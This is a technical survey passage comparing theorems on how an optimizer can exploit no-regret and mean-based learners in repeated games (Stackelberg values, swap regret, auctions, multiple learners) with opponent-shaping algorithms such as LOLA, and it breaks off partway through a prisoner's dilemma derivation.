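# Theorems about exploiting no-regret learners compared with opponent-shaping algorithms

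## Background: one player learns, the other plans

In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation many times, so each can base its next choice on what happened before. Game theorists usually assume that every player plans for how the others will react. Since about 2017, researchers have also studied games in which only one of two players does. The learner adapts to its past results by a fixed rule, without planning for its opponent's reaction. The optimizer knows that the learner is learning and chooses its moves accordingly. Theorists in computer science and economics have proved how much an optimizer can earn against various kinds of learners. Machine-learning researchers have built optimizers that are themselves learning algorithms and measured their earnings in simulated games. Such an optimizer is called a shaper because it chooses its behaviour for its effect on the opponent's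 learning.

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect in each round. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the payoffs below, and *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same ones. The learner's payoff is first in each cell.

| | Optimizer cooperates | Optimizer defects |
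|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Learner defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other does (0 instead of −1, or −2 instead of −3). In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, even though both would prefer the −1 each they would get by cooperating. The endlessly repeated game has more than one equilibrium. In one, both players use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and each gets −1 per round. In another, both always defect and each gets −2 per round.

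When one of the two players is a learner, each move by the optimizer affects both its current payoff and the record from which the learner works out its later choices. The optimizer may therefore accept low payoffs in some rounds to influence what the learner does afterward. How much it can gain this way depends on how the learner learns, and theorists classify learners mainly by their regret.

### External regret and swap regret

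Regret compares the learner's total payoff with the total that some other plan would have earned, with the opponent's moves left exactly as they were. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, write $r_{i,t}$ for the payoff that action $i$ would have given in round $t$, and $i_t$ for the action that the learner really played. Over $T$ rounds, external regret is

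$$\text{Reg} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{i,t} - r_{i_t,t} \right).$$

The benchmark here is the best single action, played in every round. Swap regret uses a more demanding benchmark. Take all the rounds in which the learner played a given action, find the action that would have paid most in just those rounds, and do the same for every other action that the learner used:

$$\text{Reg}_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{\pi(i_t),t} - r_{i_t,t} \right),$$

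where $\pi$ ranges over all rules that assign each action a replacement, possibly itself. "Replace everything by action $i$" is one such rule, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

It can be larger. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6. Suppose the learner alternates between scissors and paper, starting with scissors, while its opponent alternates between the same two actions, starting with paper. The middle columns show what each of the learner's three actions would have scored.

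| Round | Opponent plays | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Learner plays | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | −1 | −6 | 1 | Scissors | 1 |
| 2 | Scissors | 1 | −1 | −6 | Paper | −1 |
| 3 | Paper | −1 | −6 | 1 | Scissors | 1 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1 | −1 | −6 | Paper | −1 |
| Total | | 0 | −14 | −10 | | 0 |

The learner earned 0 in total. The best fixed action, rock, would also have earned 0, so the learner's external regret is zero even though it lost every second round. Both times the learner played paper, the opponent played scissors, so rock would have won. Replacing paper with rock turns those two losses into wins and gains 4 points. Scissors was already the best reply whenever the learner used it, so swap regret is 4, or 1 per round (own arithmetic, from Hartline's payoffs).

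No such example exists with two actions. External regret then already covers every replacement rule except the one that exchanges the two actions. Deng and colleagues point out that the gain from this exchange is the sum of the gains from the two fixed actions, so if neither fixed action would have done better, the exchange would not have either.

External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, which matters in the prisoner's dilemma. A learner that cooperates for 100 rounds with an opponent who plays tit-for-tat earns −100. Constant defection against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 0, so the learner's external regret is 100. But if the learner had defected throughout, the opponent would have defected from the second round on, and the learner would have ended with −198 (own arithmetic). External regret does not account for this reaction, so a learner that keeps its external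 regret low will drop cooperation that was serving it well.

### No-regret learners and mean-based learners

A no-regret learner is one whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so its average regret per round goes to zero. This rules out some sensible-looking methods, such as Follow the Leader, which always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. In a game with two actions, an opponent who can predict the learner's next choice can give that action a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing, while always playing the better of the two actions would have earned 1 in at least half of the rounds. Hartline shows that every deterministic rule fails in this way, so a no-regret learner has to randomize.

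The textbook method that does so is Multiplicative Weights. The learner gives each of its $K$ actions a weight, starting at 1. In each round it picks an action with probability proportional to the weights. It then looks at what every action would have paid and updates

$$w_{i,t} = w_{i,t-1}\, e^{\varepsilon r_{i,t}}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log K}{T}}.$$

The learner gives exponentially more weight to actions with higher past payoffs, but every action keeps some weight. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline bounds the average regret of a close variant of this method by $2\sqrt{(\ln K)/T}$, where $K$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of rounds. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.02 per round (own arithmetic).

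Multiplicative Weights has another property, and it turns out to be the one that an optimizer can use. After $t$ rounds the weight of action $i$ equals $e^{\varepsilon \sigma_{i,t}}$, where $\sigma_{i,t}$ is the total that the action would have paid up to then. So the learner's next choice depends on the past only through these totals. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, made this into a definition. A learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever

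$$\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \gamma T$$

for some other action $j$, it plays action $i$ in round $t$ with probability at most $\gamma$. It is mean-based, without further qualification, if this holds for a $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. In words: the learner almost never plays an action whose total is clearly behind the best. In the case of three actions and 10,000 rounds, an action that trails the leader by 500 points is about 190 times less likely to come up than the leader (own arithmetic).

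Being mean-based doesn't imply being no-regret, or the reverse. Follow the Leader is mean-based, since it never plays an action whose total payoff is clearly behind, but it has no regret guarantee. Some no-regret learners are not mean-based. Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to build a learner whose average swap regret also goes to zero. It runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action, and each copy weights every round by the probability of playing its action in that round. Such a learner responds when an action starts doing badly in the rounds where the learner plays it, even if the action's total payoff over all rounds is still high. A mean-based learner goes by that total, which weights early and recent rounds equally.

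### The Stackelberg value and the auction

To say that an optimizer exploits a learner, one needs a figure for what it could have earned anyway. Theorists use the Stackelberg value, which comes from a one-shot game with a fixed order of moves. The optimizer first commits in public to a strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, and the learner then gives its best response. The Stackelberg value is the most that the optimizer can earn in this way:

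$$V = \max_{\alpha} \; \max_{b \,\in\, \text{BR}(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha, b),$$

where $\alpha$ is the optimizer's mix, $\text{BR}(\alpha)$ the set of the learner's best responses to it, and $u_O$ the optimizer's payoff. If the learner has several best responses, the definition selects the one that suits the optimizer. The value is at least as high as the optimizer's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the same game, and often higher.

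A seller who posts a price is in this position, and the theory began with that case. Braverman and colleagues asked how a seller should act when it knows that the buyer behaves like a no-regret learner. Their motivation was online advertising, where bidders often use software to bid, and they cited evidence from Bing's auctions that most bidders behaved much as no-regret learners would. In their worked example, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, drawn afresh every round. Against a buyer who reasons fully, the seller's best option is to post a fixed price, which brings in 1/4 per round on average, or $T/4$ over $T$ rounds.

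Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can do better with a crude trick. In every round the buyer may stay out or bid 1. A bid of 1 wins the item for free during the first half of the game and at a price of 1 during the second half. The buyer keeps a separate tally of results for each possible value of the item. When the item is worth 1, bidding never produces a loss. When it is worth 1/2, bidding builds up a surplus of $T/4$ on the tally in the first half. The surplus then shrinks by 1/2 per round and reaches zero only at the end, so the buyer keeps overpaying until then. At a value of 1/4, the surplus is only $T/8$ and shrinks by 3/4 per round, so the buyer stops bidding two thirds of the way through the game. The seller collects $T/6$ between the halfway point and that moment, while the buyer always buys, and another $T/6$ afterwards, when it buys half the time, for a total of $T/3$.

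The buyer's no-regret guarantee holds throughout. When the item is worth 1/2 to the buyer, the buyer ends with no net gain, the same as if it had stayed out. Braverman and colleagues showed that with a more elaborate menu of bids, the seller can take almost all of the item's value to the buyer, close to $T/2$ in this example.

The auction has special features, such as a buyer with private information. Deng and colleagues studied the same question in general two-player games with finitely many actions and no private information. They used the Stackelberg value as the benchmark. Under mild conditions, an optimizer can earn arbitrarily close to that value against any no-regret learner, and in some games it can earn more if the learner is mean-based.

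### Naive learners and the experiments

Shaping research started from a different problem. Foerster and colleagues had two simple learning algorithms play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Over 50 training runs, the players averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 they would get from constant mutual defection. The researchers wanted learners that would reach a better outcome while still pursuing their own payoff. Their algorithm, LOLA, takes its name from their paper's title, "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness", and adjusts a player's policy to account for its opponent's next learning step.

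These algorithms adjust a whole policy rather than a single action. In the prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues used memory-one policies, which choose each action based only on the two players' actions in the previous round. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat always cooperates on the opening move and after any round in which the opponent cooperated, and always defects otherwise.

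The two players keep their policies fixed for an episode, a stretch of repeated play. Each policy then earns a discounted return, in which later rounds count for less:

$$V(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the player's own policy and $\phi$ those of its opponent's. The discount factor $\gamma$ is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in the definition of mean-based learners. Foerster and colleagues set it to 0.96 for the prisoner's dilemma, so a payoff 25 rounds ahead counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. They multiply the discounted sum by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the scale of a single round. Two tit-for-tat players then score −1 each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat scores −1.92, because it gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round (own arithmetic).

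A naive learner improves its policy between episodes by following the gradient of its own return:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta} V(\theta_i, \phi_i).$$

A naive learner works out which small change to its own parameters would raise its return fastest if the opponent kept its current policy, and takes a step of size $\delta$ in that direction. The opponent may well have changed its policy by the next episode. The definition of this rule includes no regret guarantee, so one has to check whether naive learners behave like no-regret learners.

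The policy game can put both kinds of learner in the same framework by treating the choice of a policy for a whole episode as a single move. This changes what counts as a mistake. In the round-by-round accounting above, a learner that cooperated with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds had a regret of 100. In the policy game, the opponent's fixed move is tit-for-tat, including its reactions to the learner, so cooperating, which yields −1, is better than defecting, which yields −1.92. The payoffs are the same in both accounts, but a theorem about low-regret learners can lead to opposite predictions depending on whether "action" means a move in one round or a policy for the whole episode.

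LOLA looks one learning step ahead. Later shapers plan for the opponent's whole learning run, the series of episodes over which a learner updates, from its starting policy to the last update. In the matrix games of Lu and colleagues a run consists of 100 updates from randomly drawn starting policies. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, call the run a trial, and let their shaper change its own parameters only after a trial has ended. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, write the shaper's task as

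$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} J(\phi_m, \theta_m)\right],$$

where $J$ is the shaper's return from one episode, $\phi_m$ and $\theta_m$ are the policies of the shaper and the learner in episode $m$ of $M$, and $\mu$ is the shaper's plan for changing its own policy as the run goes on. Early episodes count in this sum as much as late ones. A shaper may give up some return at the start if that moves the learner to a policy which pays the shaper more for the rest of the run, much as the seller gave the item away for the first half of the auction.

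### The question

Both lines of work study a player who influences its opponent's learning for later gain, but they measure success differently. The theorems give the value per round that the optimizer attains in the limit of very long play against a learner from a known class. The experiments report an average over a limited number of updates, for a shaper that had to find its plan by trial and error. Some shapers see their opponent's parameters, and others see only its moves. Lu and colleagues describe their shaper as exploiting naive learners near-optimally. They report that in the prisoner's dilemma it found an extortion strategy, a memory-one policy that holds the two players' gains over mutual defection in a fixed ratio favouring its user. The theorems are the obvious place to look for an optimum against which to check the "near-optimally" claim.

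If a shaper's payoff is below the theoretical value, the shaper may have missed the best plan, or the learning run may just have been too short for the plan to produce its gains. If the payoff is above that value, the learner may fall outside the class that the theorem covers. The questions are therefore whether shapers achieve the payoffs that the theorems prove possible and, where they do not, which assumption differs between the proof and the experiment.

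## What the theorems guarantee a player who faces a no-regret learner

Under mild conditions, an optimizer can earn at least the Stackelberg value per round in very long play against a no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues also proved several results showing that the optimizer can earn no more than this value, each requiring an extra condition on the game or the learner. When none of these conditions holds, the learner's swap regret limits how much more the optimizer can earn.

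### The floor: committing to one mix

An optimizer can reach the floor without misleading the learner. It can play the same mix of actions in every round, because a no-regret learner has to play a best response to an unchanging opponent almost all the time. The game below shows the steps (own example). As before, the learner's payoff is first in each cell.

| | Optimizer plays Up | Optimizer plays Down |
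|---|---|---|
| Learner plays Left | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Learner plays Right | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |

The optimizer always earns one point more from Up than from Down, so the only Nash equilibrium is Up with Left, where the optimizer earns 2. If the optimizer commits to Down instead, the learner's best response is Right and the optimizer earns 3. Committing to an even mix of Up and Down makes Left and Right equally good for the learner, and if the learner chooses Right, the optimizer earns 3.5, which is the Stackelberg value.

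The weak point is the tie. The definition of the Stackelberg value settles ties in the optimizer's favour, while a real learner may settle them either way. Deng and colleagues get around this by tilting the mix slightly. Let $\alpha$ be the Stackelberg mix and $b$ the response that the optimizer is after. Suppose there is a second mix $\alpha'$ against which $b$ pays the learner at least $\kappa$ more than any other action, for some $\kappa > 0$. The optimizer then plays

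$$\alpha^* = (1-\delta)\,\alpha + \delta\,\alpha'$$

in every round, with a small $\delta$. Against $\alpha^*$, the action $b$ is the only best response, and each round in which the learner plays something else costs it at least $\delta\kappa$. Since its regret grows more slowly than $T$, such rounds become a vanishing share of the total. The tilt costs the optimizer $\delta\,(V - u_O(\alpha', b))$ per round, which it can make as small as it likes by choosing a small $\delta$. So for any $\eta > 0$ the optimizer can secure at least

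$$(V - \eta)\,T - o(T),$$

where $o(T)$ stands for an amount that grows more slowly than $T$.

In the example, $\alpha'$ is Down. If the optimizer plays Down 55% of the time, it earns 3.45 whenever the learner plays Right, and the learner earns 0.1 less from Left than from Right. A smaller tilt toward Down sacrifices less but gives the learner a weaker reason to stop playing Left, so larger tilts work better in short games. Under the regret bound that Hartline gives for a variant of Multiplicative Weights, the best constant tilt guarantees the optimizer 3.24 per round over 10,000 rounds and 3.42 per round over a million (own arithmetic).

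The second mix $\alpha'$ exists only if $b$ is not weakly dominated. Here an action is weakly dominated if some other action, or a mix of others, gives the learner at least as high a payoff whatever the optimizer does. This includes exact duplicates, so D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, uses the term "very weakly dominated". Without the assumption, the floor can fail. Suppose the learner has two actions that always give it the same payoff, and the optimizer earns 1 from the first and 0 from the second. The Stackelberg value is 1, but a learner that always plays the second action has no regret and leaves the optimizer with 0 (own example). Deng and colleagues assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. Their proof needs this only for $b$, and Hartline states the condition in that weaker form.

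To use this strategy, the optimizer has to know the payoffs of the game, but not which no-regret algorithm the learner runs. It would be easier for the optimizer to run a learning algorithm too, but it could earn less that way. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that if both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, then in almost every game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would earn more per round by switching to its Stackelberg mix.

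### Three ceilings at the same height

Deng and colleagues found three conditions under which the optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value by more than $o(T)$ in total, even if it adapts to everything the learner does.

One is that the game is constant-sum, meaning that the two payoffs add up to the same number in every cell. Over the whole of play, the optimizer's moves have some average mix. A no-regret learner earns nearly as much as its best fixed action would have earned against that average. Whatever the learner gets, the optimizer doesn't, so the optimizer earns hardly more than its average mix would have brought in against a best response. By definition that is at most $V$. The order in which the optimizer played its moves drops out of the argument. (It can still matter for gains that grow more slowly than $T$.)

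In other games the learner's loss need not be the optimizer's gain, so this argument fails. The ceiling still holds if the learner has no swap regret. To see why, we can group the rounds by the learner's action, with $\alpha^b$ as the optimizer's average mix of moves in the rounds where the learner played $b$. If another action would have given the learner a clearly higher payoff against $\alpha^b$, the learner could have gained by swapping $b$ for it. A learner with no swap regret leaves such gains in only a vanishing share of rounds. So in practically every group, $b$ is a best response to $\alpha^b$ or very close to one, and the optimizer's average payoff in that group cannot be much above $V$. The optimizer's average payoff over all rounds therefore can't be much above $V$ either.

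The remaining condition is that the learner has only two actions. A no-regret learner then has no swap regret either, so the previous argument applies. In the Up–Down game above, the optimizer can therefore guarantee itself 3.5 in the long run, but no sequence of moves will earn it more.

### A game that breaks the ceiling

With three actions there is room for more. Deng and colleagues constructed the following game, in which the optimizer chooses between Top and Bottom.

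| | Optimizer plays Top | Optimizer plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays Left | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Learner plays Mid | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Learner plays Right | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The optimizer gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, Right gives it at most 0 on average, because Top with Right also gives it −2. Left always gives it 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

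Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, suppose also that the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned by the end of each stage (own arithmetic, following Hartline's account of the same game).

| End of round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's action in this stage | Optimizer earns in this stage |
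|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

While the optimizer plays Top, Left gains a small lead over Right, and Mid falls far behind. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid now earns 1 per round and Right earns 0, but Mid is still 450 points behind Right and doesn't catch up until the last round. Until then, the optimizer earns 2 per round. Its average over the whole game is 0.9, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. In Deng and colleagues' version, the payoff of 0.1 instead shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, and the optimizer's average approaches 1.

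Over the 1,000 rounds, the optimizer plays Top and Bottom equally often, as it would if it committed to an even mix. An even mix would earn it nothing on average, because the learner would play Right and the optimizer would lose 2 as often as it gained 2. By playing all the Tops first, the optimizer gets the learner to play Left against Top and Right against Bottom.

A learner that uses Multiplicative Weights moves between actions more gradually. During the first half it still plays Right fairly often, and the optimizer loses 2 each time. With the learning rate given earlier for this method, the optimizer would average about 0.48 per round over 1,000 rounds and about 0.85 over 100,000 (own arithmetic). So the plan also works against this standard algorithm, but the gain approaches its full size only in long games.

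In the simplified version, the learner earns 0 in total, as would its best fixed action, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned a point in each of the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right. Hartline explains that a learner with no swap regret avoids being exploited this way because, when it moves to Right, it starts a fresh record of what the alternatives would have earned in the rounds in which it plays Right. That record excludes Mid's old losses, so Mid moves ahead almost at once, and the optimizer starts losing 2 per round instead of gaining 2.

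### Steering the learner's totals

The example works because a mean-based learner's next move depends only on its totals, and the optimizer's moves determine how these totals change. Deng and colleagues turned this into a general method for planning against such a learner. They treat the totals of the learner's $N$ actions as the coordinates of a point that starts at the origin. Each action has a region where its total is highest, and the learner plays the action whose region contains the point.

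A plan for the optimizer is a list of steps $(\alpha_1, t_1), \dots, (\alpha_k, t_k)$, where $\alpha_i$ is a mix of actions and $t_i$ the fraction of all rounds for which the optimizer plays it. During step $i$ the point moves in a straight line, by

$$t_i \,\big(u_L(\alpha_i, b_1), \dots, u_L(\alpha_i, b_N)\big),$$

where $u_L$ is the learner's payoff. If a step crosses from one region into another, one splits it at the border. The optimizer's average payoff is then

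$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i \, u_O(\alpha_i, b_{j_i}),$$

where $b_{j_i}$ is the action whose region the point is in during step $i$.

Let $U^*$ be the highest value that any plan can reach or approach. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer with a schedule fixed in advance can get arbitrarily close to $U^*$ per round against every mean-based learner, but that no fixed schedule can guarantee more than $U^*$ against all of them. A particular mean-based algorithm could still have further weaknesses, for instance in how it breaks near-ties.

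Some simplifications make the problem smaller. Only the gaps between the actions' totals matter, so a learner with three actions needs two coordinates. With Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right as the coordinates, the Top-then-Bottom plan moves the point from (0, 0) to (50, −500), then to (0, −450) and finally to (−450, 0). The optimizer can also merge steps within one region. In the example, it would earn the same over the first 550 rounds by playing a constant mix of ten parts Top to one part Bottom, with slightly more Top to keep Left ahead (own arithmetic). Doubling the length of every step leaves the average payoff unchanged, so the optimizer can repeat a route that ends where it began, or farther out in the same direction, for as long as play lasts.

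Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best plan needs at most $N$ steps, either from the origin or as a repeating route of this kind. They left open how to find the plan.

The Top-then-Bottom plan doesn't repeat, so the optimizer has to know when play will end. If play stops after round 500, the optimizer has earned nothing. If play continues past round 1,000 and the optimizer keeps playing Bottom, the learner switches to Mid and the optimizer loses 2 per round, which erases its profit in another 450 rounds (own arithmetic). The seller in Braverman and colleagues' auction has to time its price increase for the same reason.

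The value $U^*$ applies to mean-based learners. Brown and colleagues asked how much an optimizer could earn against a no-regret learner of any kind. Let $\varphi(a,b)$ be the share of rounds in which the optimizer plays $a$ and the learner plays $b$. Low external regret restricts these shares, and within the restriction one can look for the shares that suit the optimizer best:

$$\max_{\varphi} \sum_{a,b} \varphi(a,b)\, u_O(a,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a,b} \varphi(a,b)\,\big(u_L(a,b') - u_L(a,b)\big) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } b'.$$

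This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly. No optimizer can beat the linear program's value by more than a vanishing amount per round, whatever no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

For the Top–Bottom game, the maximum is 22/21 (about 1.05, by this report's own arithmetic), reached when the players play Top and Left in 10 of every 21 rounds and Bottom and Right in the other 11. The simple Top-then-Bottom plan earns 0.9. As the payoff of 0.1 shrinks toward zero, both figures approach 1, so in that limit Top-then-Bottom is as good as any plan against any no-regret learner.

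The maximum is less informative for other games. Brown and colleagues showed that the optimizer can get this maximum against some no-regret learner, but they had to build that learner for the purpose. It follows a schedule of moves that produces the desired shares, and it switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm only if the optimizer departs from the schedule too often. They also described a class of games in which the optimizer always gets less than this maximum against mean-based learners.

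### Swap regret as a measure of what the optimizer can gain

The ceiling for learners with no swap regret holds in the limit. In any finite stretch of play, even a well-designed learner has some swap regret left. Hartline bounds what the optimizer can make of it. If the learner's average swap regret per round is $r$, then

$$\text{optimizer's average payoff} \;\le\; V + C\,r,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game but not on the learner.

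The proof refines the argument for the ceiling. For each action $b$, Hartline considers the most the optimizer could earn from a mix against which $b$ is within $r$ of a best response. With $r = 0$, the largest of these amounts is the Stackelberg value $V$. Each amount is the optimal value of a linear program in which $r$ loosens a constraint, so it exceeds $V$ by at most a constant times $r$. Hartline then averages over the learner's actions, as before.

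In the Top–Bottom game, $C$ is 2. If the learner tolerates a loss of up to $r$ from playing Right instead of Mid, the optimizer can raise the share of Bottom to $(1+r)/2$ and earn $2r$. The learner in the example had a swap regret of 0.45 per round, and the optimizer earned 0.9, exactly the maximum under the bound (own arithmetic).

The constant $C$ can be very large. Hartline gives a game in which the optimizer earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, from playing Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best response is Right if the optimizer plays Up with any positive probability. But the learner loses only 0.01 by playing Left against Up, so $C$ is 100. A learner whose swap regret is 0.01 per round can play Left against Up in every round, which earns the optimizer 1 per round.

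The learner's swap regret has to fall to 0.001 to keep the optimizer's gain below 0.1. If the learner uses an algorithm tuned for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound Hartline quotes guarantees this only after about 5.5 million rounds (own arithmetic). In games where the learner has little at stake, the ceiling on the optimizer's gain may therefore have little practical effect over any realistic length of play.

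Conversely, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if an algorithm has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns $R/2$ more in total than the Stackelberg value would bring. Having no swap regret is therefore the only general protection for a learner that doesn't know in advance which game it will play.

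Their construction is short. Take a sequence of payoffs on which the algorithm does badly, and let $\pi$ be the replacement rule that would have gained it $R$. Give the optimizer actions with which it can reproduce this sequence, so that the algorithm makes the same mistakes again. Then define the optimizer's payoff as half of what the learner would gain from the replacement:

$$u_O(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u_L(a,\pi(b)) - u_L(a,b)\big).$$

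The optimizer earns $R/2$ by replaying the sequence. If it instead commits to a fixed mixed strategy, the learner best responds and the optimizer earns at most 0.

In Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors, the learner had a swap regret of 4 over four rounds, all from playing paper when rock would have won. Under the payoff rule above, an optimizer that repeated the opponent's moves would earn 1 in each of the two rounds when the learner played paper and 0 in the other two, for a total of 2, or half the swap regret (this report's calculation).

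The result is limited as a practical warning. The optimizer has to know the algorithm well enough to find a sequence on which it fails, and the optimizer's payoffs in the constructed game may not resemble those of any game people would want to play. An algorithm with high swap regret can also be safe from exploitation in some games, such as constant-sum games.

The link between swap regret and exploitability also needs changes when the learner has private information, like the buyer in the auction. Running a separate algorithm with no swap regret for each possible value of the item does not always protect such a learner. Mansour and colleagues found games in which an optimizer still beats the corresponding Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. They defined a stricter kind of regret whose absence is sufficient for protection and a somewhat weaker kind whose absence is necessary, but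 could not find one that was both. According to *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026), Arunachaleswaran and colleagues closed the gap in 2025 with a measure called profile swap regret.

### Several learners

When the optimizer faces two or more learners instead of one, even its minimum payoff may not be guaranteed, because the learners also respond to one another. A Stackelberg outcome then requires the learners, knowing the optimizer's mixed strategy, to be in equilibrium with one another. There may be several such equilibria, some good for the optimizer and others bad.

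D'Andrea gives an example with an optimizer and two learners, who each earn 1 if they coordinate and 0 if they don't. The learners can coordinate on either of two outcomes, one of which pays the optimizer 0 and the other 1. The optimizer has only one action, so it can't influence which outcome they reach. If the learners start with the outcome that pays the optimizer 0, neither ever has a reason to switch, and the optimizer earns 0 forever. Its Stackelberg value is still 1 by the usual definition, which selects the equilibrium that pays the optimizer most.

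D'Andrea shows that the floor fails even if the benchmark is lowered by assuming that the learners settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer. In a second example, every equilibrium between the learners gives the optimizer 0, but two no-regret learners can cycle through three outcomes, one of which is a failure to coordinate that gives the optimizer a payoff of −1. The optimizer's average payoff is then −1/3.

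The cycle is possible because the learners' moves are correlated, even though each learner chooses alone. Over time, learners with no swap regret approach the set of correlated equilibria, which is larger than the set of Nash equilibria. A correlated equilibrium works as if a mediator drew a combination of actions and told each player only its own action, and no player could gain by choosing a different one. D'Andrea therefore proposes a lower floor, which is the highest payoff the optimizer can secure by choosing a mix if the learners respond with the correlated equilibrium among them that is worst for the optimizer. D'Andrea proves that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value per round if the learners have no internal regret, a condition closely related to no swap regret that considers replacing only one action at a time.

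The ceiling also changes when the optimizer faces several learners. Collina and colleagues use a different benchmark, the most the optimizer can earn by playing one fixed mix throughout. They call a group of learners jointly non-manipulable if the optimizer can't beat this benchmark in the long run by varying its play. A single no-regret learner meets this condition exactly when it has no swap regret, but several learners can each have no swap regret and still fail to meet it.

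Their example has two learners and an optimizer, each choosing 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learners differ from each other. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm, a version of Blum and Mansour's, and randomize separately. If the optimizer alternates strictly between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to even odds and differ about half the time. If it flips a fair coin every round, one number will sometimes come up more often by chance. Both learners then lean toward that number, so they differ less often. Any other fixed mix also makes them lean the same way, so alternation beats every fixed mix.

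The advantage that Collina and colleagues establish is only about 0.00001 per round (own arithmetic from their constants), though it does not vanish as play goes on. It also falls short of exploitation in the earlier sense. When the optimizer flips a fair coin, the learners' best responses include one in which the first always plays 0 and the second always plays 1. The optimizer's Stackelberg value under the favourable definition is therefore 1, twice what alternation earns (own arithmetic). With one learner, beating every fixed mix is nearly the same as beating the Stackelberg value, but with several learners the two can differ widely.

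If the learners could share random numbers that the optimizer doesn't see, they could act as one player and the results for a single learner would apply. Collina and colleagues show that the learners can also protect themselves without shared randomness. The learners track how far past play has departed from outcomes in which they were in equilibrium with each other. In every round, they have to compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game designed to correct the departure, and play their parts of it. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The learners have to know one another's payoffs but not the optimizer's.

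Computing a Nash equilibrium can take impractically long in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. Their proof, which resembles the construction by Mansour and colleagues, starts with any game between two learners and adds an optimizer whose payoff is the amount that one of the learners would gain by changing its action. If the optimizer can earn almost nothing in some round, neither learner can gain much by changing, so the learners must be close to a Nash equilibrium. A fast method for making learners jointly non-manipulable in every game would therefore also find approximate Nash equilibria quickly, and most computer scientists believe no method can do that.

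## What the theorems predict for the games used in the experiments

The theorems' predictions for the repeated prisoner's dilemma depend on whether the learner chooses single moves or whole policies for an episode. In the long run, an optimizer can earn at most −2 per round against a no-regret learner that chooses single moves, but close to −0.5 against one that chooses policies. The distinction makes no difference in matching pennies or Chicken, the other two matrix games that Lu and colleagues used.

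### The prisoner's dilemma, one move at a time

The learner earns one point less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the optimizer does in that round. Its external regret therefore equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated, so a no-regret learner's share of cooperative rounds must approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

The optimizer earns at most −2 in a round when the learner defects and at most 0 in a round when the learner cooperates. Its total over $T$ rounds is therefore at most

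$$-2T + 2\,\text{Reg}.$$

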